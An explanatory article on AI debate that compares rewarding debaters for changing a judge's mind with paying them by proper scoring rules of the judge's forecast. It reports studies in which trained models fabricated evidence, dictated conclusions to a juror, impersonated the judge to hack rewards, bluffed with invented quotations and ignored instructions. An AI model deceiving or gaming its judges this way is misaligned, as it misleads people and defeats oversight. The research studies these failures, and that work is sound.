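# Rewarding AI debaters for their judges' accuracy and calibration instead of for changing minds

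## How debaters are paid, and how forecasts are scored

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system on questions that its supervisor cannot answer alone. Two debaters, often two copies of one language model, argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Training then rewards the debater whose side the judge ends up believing. This is a belief-change reward, which rises with the judge's final belief in the debater's side, or with the shift towards it, regardless of which side is correct. Training could instead reward a debater when the judge ends up accurate and suitably confident. The study of forecasting already supplies formulas for this when the correct answer eventually becomes known, but it is much less clear what to reward when the answer never does.

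### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) addressed a limit on human feedback. People can train a model by demonstrating a task, such as labelling images. If a task is too hard for them to perform, they can often still judge the result. For example, nobody can work the joints of a strange simulated robot by hand, but anyone can see whether it has done a backflip. On even harder tasks, people may not be able to judge the result either, because an answer may have a flaw too subtle for them to spot. The researchers proposed having a second model look for the flaw and letting the first one respond.

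Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's win is the other's loss. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two opponents, each trying to win, thought decisive, rather than a full list of considerations about either place.

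The scheme depends on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, debaters persuade best by telling the truth, so rewarding them for persuasion also makes them honest. Irving and colleagues regarded the claim as an empirical question to test in each setting.

Debaters are trained on verdicts through reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. People are too slow to judge every debate, so in the 2018 proposal a second model learns to predict their verdicts and judges in their place. Researchers now often leave humans out entirely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model both to solve mathematics problems, as the generator, and to attack the solutions, as the critic. A weaker model judged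 each exchange eight times. If the generator won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues did not use the correct answers to the problems in that reward, only to measure how the training was going. They found that the judge kept distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones for much longer than when a single model trained against it without a critic. So a reward for persuasion can be useful, at least in mathematics and with a cap on the length of the critic's replies.

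### A story the judge has not read

An experiment with human debaters shows most clearly who earns what. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University as debaters and judges for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Twelve of them were undergraduates on the debate team. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, about 27,700 characters long on average, which the judge had not read and could not read. The judge saw a hard comprehension question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each debater argued for the answer they had been randomly assigned.

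In one turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation from the story. The software highlighted real quotations, so the judge could rely on those; the rest was the debater's word. The judge gave a probability for each answer at the outset and again after every round, and then either stopped or asked for another round. When the debate ended, the scores were:

judge's score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

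debater's score = log₂(probability given to the debater's own answer)

A base-2 logarithm turns a probability of 1 into 0, a half into −1 and a quarter into −2, so every score is zero or below, and closer to zero is better. The scores were points on a leaderboard, and Michael and colleagues asked everyone to maximise them. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores.

Suppose a judge asks for two extra rounds and stops at 90 per cent for answer A.

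| | If A is correct | If B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | −0.25 | −3.42 |
| Debater for A | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Debater for B | −3.32 | −3.32 |

Only the judge's row depends on whether A is true. The debater for A earns −0.15 for persuading the judge, whether A is true or false. This is the final-belief form of a belief-change reward. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used the other form, final belief minus initial belief, to train a model that had no opponent. The model's fabrications more than quadrupled.

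The round penalty keeps the judge from extracting the whole story, quotation by quotation. Michael and colleagues set it at 0.05 so that a judge who was 90 per cent confident would still gain from another round that raised their confidence by only two percentage points. They left it out of the debaters' formula because including it would have given debaters who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

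The original proposal deliberately rewards debaters for persuasion and relies on their opponents to keep them in check. Debaters choose their own answers, and can even choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. In this experiment, the assigned sides forced one debater in every pair to argue for something false. That is useful for testing whether the truth wins, but it means that half the debaters earned their points by misleading someone.

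Judges were right in 84 per cent of the human debates. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and judges were right in 74 per cent of cases. When GPT-4 replaced the humans, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at quoting the story and at lying. With GPT-4 as an adviser, judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than for the right one (74 per cent), whereas dishonest human advisers fooled them 40 per cent of the time.

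Those figures are from 2023, and the GPT-4 result in particular is weak evidence about present models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known science and technology, with no hidden text. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it, while a single adviser produced no gain. The improvement is real, but the final accuracy is not far above the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Results were mixed when weaker AI models judged. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent in one comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be chance.

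### Scoring a probability

The judge's formula is a scoring rule, which takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. Some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster is 70 per cent sure that something is true, and the penalty is the distance between their report and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false. An honest report of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.3 if the thing is true and 0.7 if it is false, so the forecaster expects an average penalty of 0.42. Reporting 1 lowers that average to 0.30, because the penalty is 0 if the thing is true and 1 if it is false.

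A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

Squaring the distance is enough to make the rule strictly proper. The result is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, credits the meteorologist Brier with showing in 1950 that nobody can game it. Write q for what the forecaster believes and p for what they report. The expected score is then

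q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so the report cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. The forecaster who is 70 per cent sure receives an average penalty of 0.21 for an honest report of 70 per cent, 0.25 for a report of 90 per cent, and 0.30 for a report of certainty.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true, and higher is better. It is also strictly proper. Michael and colleagues prove this for their judges by showing that the expected loss from misreporting equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The penalty for extra rounds does not depend on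 the reported probability, so it gives the judge no reason to misreport.

The Brier score and the log score penalise confident mistakes differently. A forecaster who gave 90 per cent to something false has a Brier score of 0.81, and one who gave 99 per cent has 0.98, which is not much worse. On the log score (base 2), the same forecasts earn −3.32 and −6.64, and a forecast of 100 per cent earns minus infinity. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, thought this heavy penalty a drawback in teaching, since one mistake can ruin a whole record and make people afraid to give high probabilities. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, a similar site, uses the log score. Conventions vary, so published figures may not be directly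 comparable. Greenberg, for example, writes the log score with the opposite sign and sums the Brier score over both outcomes, which doubles it for a yes-or-no question.

Properness is a guarantee only about the person whose belief goes into the formula. The debater's score in the story experiment uses the same logarithm as the judge's, but it is not a proper scoring rule because it does not include the outcome.

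Good forecasts are both calibrated and informative. They are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that things called 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. They are informative to the extent that they separate the cases that turn out true from those that turn out false. Someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that strictly proper scores reward both calibration and informativeness. The judges in the story experiment were overconfident at the top of the scale. When they were at least 95 per cent confident after a human debate, they were right 88 per cent of the time.

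### What makes a proposition contested

Every question in the story experiment had an answer key, but the debaters afterwards rated about one question in ten as completely arguable. Strictly speaking, the judge's task was to guess which answer the question's author had marked as correct. A contested proposition is a claim on which informed people disagree and which no agreed procedure settles at the time of the debate, so it has no answer key. Such claims differ in what happens after the debate.

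Some claims resolve later, meaning that anyone can eventually check the forecast against an outcome. Economists may disagree today about whether a tariff will cut steel imports by a fifth within two years, but their forecasts can be scored once the customs figures are available.

Other claims could be checked now, but nobody will pay to check every one. Examples include whether a large program contains a security hole and whether a summary is faithful to thousands of pages of documents. Kenton and colleagues give summarising long documents as an example of work for which training has no ready answer key. Outcomes can be available for a sample of these claims if someone pays to check them.

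Some questions will never be settled, because no record or measurement can answer them. Examples are whether the First World War would have broken out without the assassination in Sarajevo, and whether a country ought to accept slower growth for the sake of equality. Support for debate is weakest on such questions. Irving and colleagues conceded that a person could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. Michael and colleagues list political and ethical issues among the things they did not test, and their judges had no prior opinions about the stories they were given.

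Real disputes tend to mix the three. An argument over a minimum wage is partly about next year's employment figures, partly about what an expensive study of payroll records would find, and partly about whether higher pay justifies some lost jobs. Someone designing a reward has to separate these questions because no single formula can score them all.

### Other ways to pay a debater

A forecast-score reward gives the debater more when the judge's final probability scores better against the outcome. The debaters' rows in the table above would then depend on whether the proposition is true, as the judge's row does. This reward requires a proposition that eventually resolves, or someone willing to fund a check of whether it is true.

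With an audit penalty, an auditor checks a sample of the claims a debater made and reduces the debater's reward for each one found to be false. This suits matters that take a lot of work to check. It can also be used in debates that are never resolved, since an argument about Sarajevo still contains dates, quotations and troop numbers that can be checked.

Debaters can be rewarded for appropriate uncertainty, which means leaving the judge as unsure as the evidence warrants. The idea goes back to the original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, in which the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. They also recognized that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain.

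## What training on belief change produces

A belief-change reward requires only the judge's stated probability, so it is easier to use than the alternatives. Whether the alternatives are worth the extra effort depends on what debaters learn when they are rewarded only for changing the judge's belief. Experiments have had opposite results, and the main difference between them is whether the debater faces an opponent.

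### A prosecutor with no defence

Wei and colleagues took 1,221 cases from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a list of evidence. A small language model played the prosecutor and could read the whole list. A larger model played the juror and saw only the charge and what the prosecutor chose to present. The prosecutor made three speeches, and after each one the juror gave a probability of guilt. The reward was the overall shift in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

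One version of the juror was sceptical, starting with a belief of 10 per cent and told to change its mind reluctantly. Over 100 training steps, the average shift in its belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 when the prosecutor had 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and from 0.37 to 0.86 when it had 8 billion. A shift of 0.86 puts the juror's average final belief at about 96 per cent. Wei and colleagues measured the prosecutor's tactics rather than the juror's accuracy. But the evidence was stronger in some of the 100 test cases than in others, and a juror who ends up nearly certain in almost every case can't be telling strong cases from weak ones.

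The prosecutor's fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the Old Bailey records end long before surveillance video existed. The prosecutor also announced that the probability of guilt was now over 90 per cent. Wei and colleagues call this tactic belief coercion, in which the speaker dictates the conclusion instead of arguing for it.

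The smaller prosecutor fabricated more often after training against a sceptical juror than after training against a neutral one, whose belief began at 50 per cent. It fabricated something in nearly all games after training with the sceptical juror, compared with 73 per cent after training with the neutral one. A language model counted the fabrications, and people who checked its verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95 per cent of them.

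Instructions didn't help much either. The standard prompt already included an instruction to be honest. Wei and colleagues tried a longer prompt that defined every forbidden tactic, and also trained some prosecutors on clean examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Together, the two measures cut the smaller prosecutor's misaligned tactics by 45 per cent before it was rewarded for belief change, but much of that reduction disappeared once training with the reward began. The model sometimes named the prohibited tactics in its private reasoning and then used them in its speeches.

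Some of the fabrications seem to be mistakes rather than lies. Wei and colleagues asked the models that had played prosecutor whether the claims they had invented were true. As training went on, the models became worse at spotting these inventions, even though the inventions became easier to spot. Extra training made their detection nearly perfect, but they used about as many misaligned tactics per game as before. A model that can detect a false claim has no incentive to leave it out if the reward is the same either way.

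### Which tactics the reward favours

Wei and colleagues measured what they call the reward landscape to find out which tactics moved the juror. They listed 42 persuasive tactics, classing 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. They collected 8,800 games with the sceptical juror, using several prompts so that rare tactics would also appear, and recorded the tactics used and the juror's final belief in each game.

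Some cases are easier to win and some prompts make a model more persuasive in general, so a plain correlation between tactics and belief would be misleading. The researchers removed the average effect of each case, and of each combination of model and prompt, from both the beliefs and the tactics. For example, if the juror usually ends at 80 per cent in a certain case, a game that ends at 90 per cent counts as ten points better than expected. The researchers then looked for tactics that were unusually common in games like that.

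Misrepresenting real evidence, belief coercion and false information were among the tactics most strongly linked to larger shifts in belief, and their use also grew the most during training. Logical appeals were positively linked to larger shifts too, as was anchoring, which sets an early piece of information as the reference point for what follows. So honest argument is also rewarded. The reward for a given shift is the same whether logic or an imaginary note produced it, and Wei and colleagues conclude that training can settle on whichever rewarded tactic is easiest to discover.

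The set-up made lying unusually easy. There was no defence lawyer, and the juror was told that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that any evidence revealed was always true. A juror following those instructions had good reason to believe the handwritten note. The models were also small, though a 14-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The experiment is good evidence about a lone persuader whose listener can't check anything. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty for misaligned tactics, the prosecutor used fewer of them and persuaded less.

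### Persuading people about politics

Human listeners have knowledge that the juror lacked, and they aren't told to trust the speaker. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, and its ratings correlated well (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

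One of their methods comes close to rewarding belief change. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant received the one predicted to change their mind most. For the open-source Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

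That loss is small, but other comparisons showed larger ones. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.50 points further than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The most persuasive prompt was an instruction to use plenty of facts and evidence. With that prompt, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other prompts.

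Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. The averages for all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16 per cent. The most persuasive combinations therefore made six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

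Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the false claims made the models more persuasive. When they told one large model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive than before. Across all their conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. People responded to the amount of information, and models that produced more of it made more errors.

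This differs from the Old Bailey result, where false information went along with larger shifts. One possible reason is that the juror was told to believe the evidence. Another is that Wei and colleagues' adjustment did not remove the effect of making more claims, so some of the apparent benefit of inventing evidence may come from having more to say. A designer could use a reward to discourage falsehoods without making the debater much less persuasive if the falsehoods are mostly a by-product, but not if they cause the larger shifts.

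Hackenburg and colleagues could check whether the claims were accurate but not whether the conclusions were correct, because most political positions can't be marked right or wrong. A model that states ten true facts, all favouring one side, gets a perfect accuracy score and may still leave the listener with a lopsided view.

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) also trained small models directly on this kind of contested topic. It rewarded them for increasing another model's agreement with claims about politics, philosophy and the environment that the other model initially disagreed with. Because language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, Han and colleagues asked about both and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1. They divided any gain by the room left for improvement, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 earned as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

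After training on belief change, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters shifted listeners' agreement by an average of 21.8 points, up from 12.4. Adding tools that predicted the listener's objections raised the average to 24.4, about twice the figure for GPT-4o, a far larger model without such training. But the score measures only agreement, so it would have risen just as much if every listener had moved further from the truth.

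### Adding an opponent

The evidence in favour of the usual reward comes from experiments in which two sides compete. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden stories and verified quotations of Michael and colleagues' experiment, but used language models as the debaters. They made the debaters more persuasive without training them, by having each one write up to 16 versions of an argument and using another model to select the version most likely to convince the judge.

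As the debaters became more persuasive, the judge found the right answer more often. Persuasiveness helped both sides, but it helped the debater with the correct answer more. But when a lone adviser argued, selecting the most persuasive arguments made judges less accurate, because the advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for the truth, leaving more room for improvement in arguing against it.

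Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with the strongest debaters, 78 per cent with a lone adviser and 60 per cent with no help. Model judges were right 76, 54 and 48 per cent of the time in the same three conditions. Human judges were also better calibrated after a debate than after hearing one adviser, and if anything they were slightly underconfident.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went further and trained the debaters. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters debated copies of itself about the same kind of stories, and its reward was the probability that the judge gave to its side. Debaters trained on the probability itself won slightly more often than those trained on its logarithm, the formula on Michael and colleagues' leaderboard.

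Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the reward didn't use the answer key. Training a lone adviser the same way produced no such gain, but it didn't make the judge noticeably worse, as happened in Khan and colleagues' experiment. This difference may be because Arnesen and colleagues first trained their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts, which corrected its tendency to agree with whoever was speaking. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo without this training.

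The two kinds of training also taught different habits. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than at the start. The advisers came to quote less, though that trend was barely significant, and they mostly repeated the same passages. The debaters' success carried over almost perfectly to a different judge, GPT-4o. The advisers' success carried over only in part, apparently because they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

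Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because each side would expose the other's errors. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by varying how much the judge heard.

| What the judge heard | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for one answer | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| An adviser for each answer, side by side, neither seeing the other's speech | 75% |
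| A debate | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from hearing the evidence for both answers, and rebuttal added little. Single-turn debates, where the debaters couldn't reply to each other, were as useful as two-turn debates. An opponent may matter more during training, because unsupported assertions look weak next to a speech full of quotations, so debaters stop being rewarded for them.

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and the gains were modest. Arnesen and colleagues describe the wider record of debate as mixed.

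### The 2026 mathematics experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a stronger test of training in August 2026, using competition-style mathematics. They trained the generator alone, alongside a critic, and on the correct answers. The last of these shows roughly how well any judge-based reward could do. At its best, the generator solved 72.6 per cent of new problems when trained alone, 74.7 per cent with a critic and 77.3 per cent with the correct answers. The critic therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training alone and training on the correct answers.

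The two-point difference is small and matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the generator's accuracy fell as training continued, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and was doing so in about 90 per cent of its solutions before training was a third complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy levelled off and stayed there. That stability is valuable where no answer key exists, because nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

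The critic also learned bad habits. It pointed out steps the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and sometimes insisted, in bold type and capital letters, that a solution was hopeless. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. They kept the game balanced by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think that without some such restriction, debate training is likely to produce debaters that fool the judge.

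When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

As in the Old Bailey experiment, the reward overrode the instructions. Critics prompted to confirm correct solutions ended up as hostile as critics prompted to attack. But generators told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore their instructions and solve the problems, because correct solutions were the easiest way to win.

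Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest critic because they keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic is there to put pressure on the generator, much as a defence lawyer puts pressure on a prosecutor. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who reads a debate to decide what to believe about a contested proposition. The critic's speeches are half of what that person reads, and they may believe any false claims in them.

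Kenton and colleagues also tried something close to rewarding a debater for the judge's accuracy. They used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether that meant attacking a solution or defending it. Progress was slow, even though the same model easily learned to classify solutions as right or wrong. It could recognise the truth but struggled to get the judge to accept it. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Besides the expense of obtaining outcomes, replacing the usual reward therefore has the drawback that the new one may be harder for a debater to learn from.

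Other recent results are less favourable to debate. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment on easier problems by Wells and colleagues (2026), the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to those problems being too easy for the models.

### What a contested proposition lacks

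The experiments differ in several ways at once, but some of them changed only one thing.

| Experiment | Opponent | What the judge could check | Effect of more training or selection for persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | No | Nothing | Many more fabrications |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No | Whatever participants knew or looked up | Fewer accurate claims |
| Khan and colleagues, lone adviser | No | Quotations | Less accurate judges |
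| Khan and colleagues, debate | Yes | Quotations | More accurate judges |
| Arnesen and colleagues, lone adviser | No | Quotations | No clear change |
| Arnesen and colleagues, debate | Yes | Quotations | More accurate judges |
| Kenton and colleagues, generator alone | No | The working | Judge soon fooled |
| Kenton and colleagues, with critic | Yes | The working | Judge reliable for much longer |

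In each of the last three pairs, the questions and the checkable material stayed the same, so the presence of an opponent best explains the difference. There is little reason to reward a lone persuader for changing beliefs. Having an opponent is the easiest condition to meet, because a designer can supply one for any proposition, however contested.

Checkable evidence is harder to provide. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence, because without it the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. If the opponent objected, the judge would have only one debater's word against the other's. A contested proposition usually has some evidence that a judge can check. In an argument over the minimum wage, a judge can confirm that a payroll study exists and that a debater has quoted it correctly. But a quotation tool can't settle how well findings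 from one city apply to another, which is a matter of judgement.

By definition, a contested proposition has no known answer. Debaters could still be trained on such propositions, since the successful debaters learned from the judge's verdicts alone, but no one could find out whether the training had worked. The answer key also influenced the choice of questions in the experiments. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the correct answer and called it unambiguous. On such questions the story favours one side, and a skilled debater on that side has better material to quote. The same filter would remove every contested proposition. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

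The unambiguous questions also make a problem with confidence hard to see. When one answer is plainly correct, the ideal judge ends up close to certain, so the debater on the right side earns more by moving the judge towards the ideal. But suppose the evidence supports a probability of 60 per cent. One debater then gains by pushing the judge above 60 and the other by pushing the judge below it. Their efforts might cancel out if they are equally skilled. Otherwise, the judge's final probability will partly reflect which debater argued better, and a belief-change reward gives neither of them any reason to correct it.

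## Paying debaters by the score of the judge's forecast

A forecast-score reward gives debaters a reason to correct an overconfident judge, because their pay depends on the outcome as well as on the judge's belief. It works in five steps:

1. The judge reads the proposition and states a probability, p₀, before hearing any argument.
2. The debaters argue.
3. The judge states a new probability, p₁.
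4. The trainer waits for the proposition to resolve.
5. The trainer scores both probabilities against the outcome and pays the difference.

debater's pay = S(p₁, outcome) − S(p₀, outcome)

S is a strictly proper scoring rule, written so that higher is better. The log score already has that form, and the Brier score needs a minus sign.

Suppose the proposition is that a tariff will cut steel imports by a fifth within two years, and the debate moves the judge from 0.5 to 0.8. On the base-2 log score, which counts in bits, the pay is:

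if true: log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.32 + 1 = +0.68

if false: log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 = −2.32 + 1 = −1.32

The possible loss is almost twice the possible gain, so the move raises the score on average only if the claim is likely enough. If the claim's real probability is q, the expected gain and loss balance when 0.68q = 1.32(1 − q), which gives q = 0.66. On the Brier score, the gain is 0.21, the loss is 0.39, and the balance point is 0.65. The Brier balance point is always halfway between the judge's two probabilities, because the forecast closer to q scores better on average. A belief-change reward would give 0.3 to the debater who argued for the claim, whether the claim was true or false.

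### Where expected pay peaks

Nobody knows the true probability during the debate, so a debater has to act on an estimate. The table shows what a debater who gives the claim a probability of 0.8 can expect to earn, depending on the final forecast of a judge who started at 0.5.

| Judge's final probability | Belief-change reward | Log-score pay (bits) | Brier-score pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.050 |
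| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.080 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.090 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.080 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.068 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | −0.34 | 0.054 |

The belief-change reward keeps rising as the judge approaches certainty. Both forecast-score columns peak at 0.80, the debater's own estimate. With q now standing for that estimate, the expected pay under the log score is

q log₂ p₁ + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p₁) − [q log₂ p₀ + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p₀)]

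The debate can't change the part in square brackets, because the judge stated p₀ beforehand. The rest is the expected log score of someone who believes q and reports p₁. The log score is strictly proper, so this is highest when p₁ = q. The debater therefore does best by getting the judge to report q, and a debater who already agrees with the judge's first probability can't expect to gain by changing it.

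Subtracting the first score stops a debater from earning a high score on a question the judge had nearly right to begin with, and it doesn't change what the debater should aim for.

The formula is the same whichever side a debater argues. A debater who is assigned to argue against the tariff claim but privately thinks it 80 per cent likely also expects the highest reward from leaving the judge at 80. Two copies of one model would probably have similar estimates, so both would expect the highest reward from about the same forecast. This makes it hard to keep them opposed and to decide which of them earned the reward.

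### One writer and a simulated reader

The closest existing system has a single writer, no opponent, and a simulated reader in place of the judge. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, to write paragraphs that would leave readers with well-calibrated beliefs. They used trivia questions with known answers. For each question, the model wrote a paragraph about the topic. The simulated reader then saw the question and the paragraph, and divided probability among the possible answers. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

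The instructions told readers to ignore what they already knew. Because readers had no informed starting belief, there was no initial score to subtract when calculating the reward.

Training took three stages. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior a model sometimes shows, so the researchers first taught Llama to express doubt. For each of 10,000 questions, they collected eight paragraphs and had Claude 2 merge them into one that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often. If seven of the eight gave the same answer, for example, the merged paragraph would express high confidence in it. Llama then learned to imitate the merged paragraphs.

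Band and colleagues next built a reader that needed little compute. Claude made forecasts from paragraphs on another 20,000 questions, and two smaller models were trained to copy it. One listed the answers that a paragraph offered, and the other gave each answer a probability. Because the second model rated answers separately, its probabilities didn't have to add up to 1, and the writer could have raised its reward by making every answer look likely. They therefore subtracted a penalty for any gap between the total and 1, and proved that a large enough penalty makes the reward strictly proper again.

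The last stage was reinforcement learning on 40,000 more questions. A further penalty kept the writer close to its starting point, to make it less likely to exploit the cheap reader's mistakes. For comparison, the researchers trained another model from the same base and rewarded it for including the correct answer.

| Training | Accuracy, simulated reader | Calibration error, simulated reader | Accuracy, human readers | Calibration error, human readers |
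|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Imitating merged paragraphs only | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Imitation, then reward for the reader's forecast | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident readers were and how often they were right, so 0.108 means a gap of about 11 percentage points. Comparing against the first row overstates the benefit of the forecast reward. The model in that row never expressed doubt, so the researchers fixed the simulated reader's confidence at 100 per cent, which makes the calibration error equal to the error rate. The second row is a fairer comparison. It shows that training the model to express doubt by imitation brought most of the improvement. The forecast reward then removed about a third of the remaining calibration error and raised accuracy by about three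 points.

The trained model's stated confidence varied widely instead of clustering around its average accuracy. In a biography of Rory Byrne, a racing-car designer, it gave a 75 per cent chance that he had been a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and wrote that it was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Calibration error was higher on unfamiliar subjects, at 0.213 on science exam questions and 0.342 on biomedical ones. The forecast reward still improved on imitation alone in both cases.

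The human results need careful interpretation. Band and colleagues tested 117 crowdworkers on one example, gave an hour-long test to the 32 who passed, and hired the best 15. They later dropped five whose labels had stopped agreeing with Claude's, which would tend to make people and the simulated reader look more alike. The labels covered 1,008 questions, with a paragraph from each of the three models.

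Workers saw the correct answer alongside the question and paragraph. They reported how confident the paragraph made them in its leading answer and whether that answer was right. They were told to take the paragraph literally, so a worker who read "75 per cent" was supposed to report 75 per cent. The study is good evidence that people can recognize the confidence a model states. It didn't test whether they can decide how much weight to give an argument, often without a stated number, as a judge in a debate must.

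### Later work, and the missing experiment

*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025) later also based a model's reward partly on a second model's forecast. The first model was trained to reason about which of two images people would prefer. The second model, the listener, read this reasoning without the final answer and gave a probability, p, for the image that people had actually chosen. Half the reward for content came from the first model's own accuracy, and the other half came from the listener's forecast through the formula max(0, p − 0.5).

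Accuracy on the standard test rose only from 67.2 to 67.4 per cent. On newer images, where human voters largely agreed, it rose from 72 to 76 per cent, and the share of answers that contradicted the model's own reasoning fell from 10.1 to 8.3 per cent. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with one fixed sentence, the listener-trained model's accuracy dropped to 70 per cent while the ordinary model's didn't drop, which suggests that training with the listener made the model's answers depend on its reasoning.

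However, the listener formula is not a proper scoring rule. If the reasoning supports 70 per cent for one image, leaving the listener at 70 per cent earns an average reward of 0.14, while leaving it at 100 per cent earns 0.35. A debater rewarded this way would have the same reason to exaggerate as one rewarded for changing beliefs.

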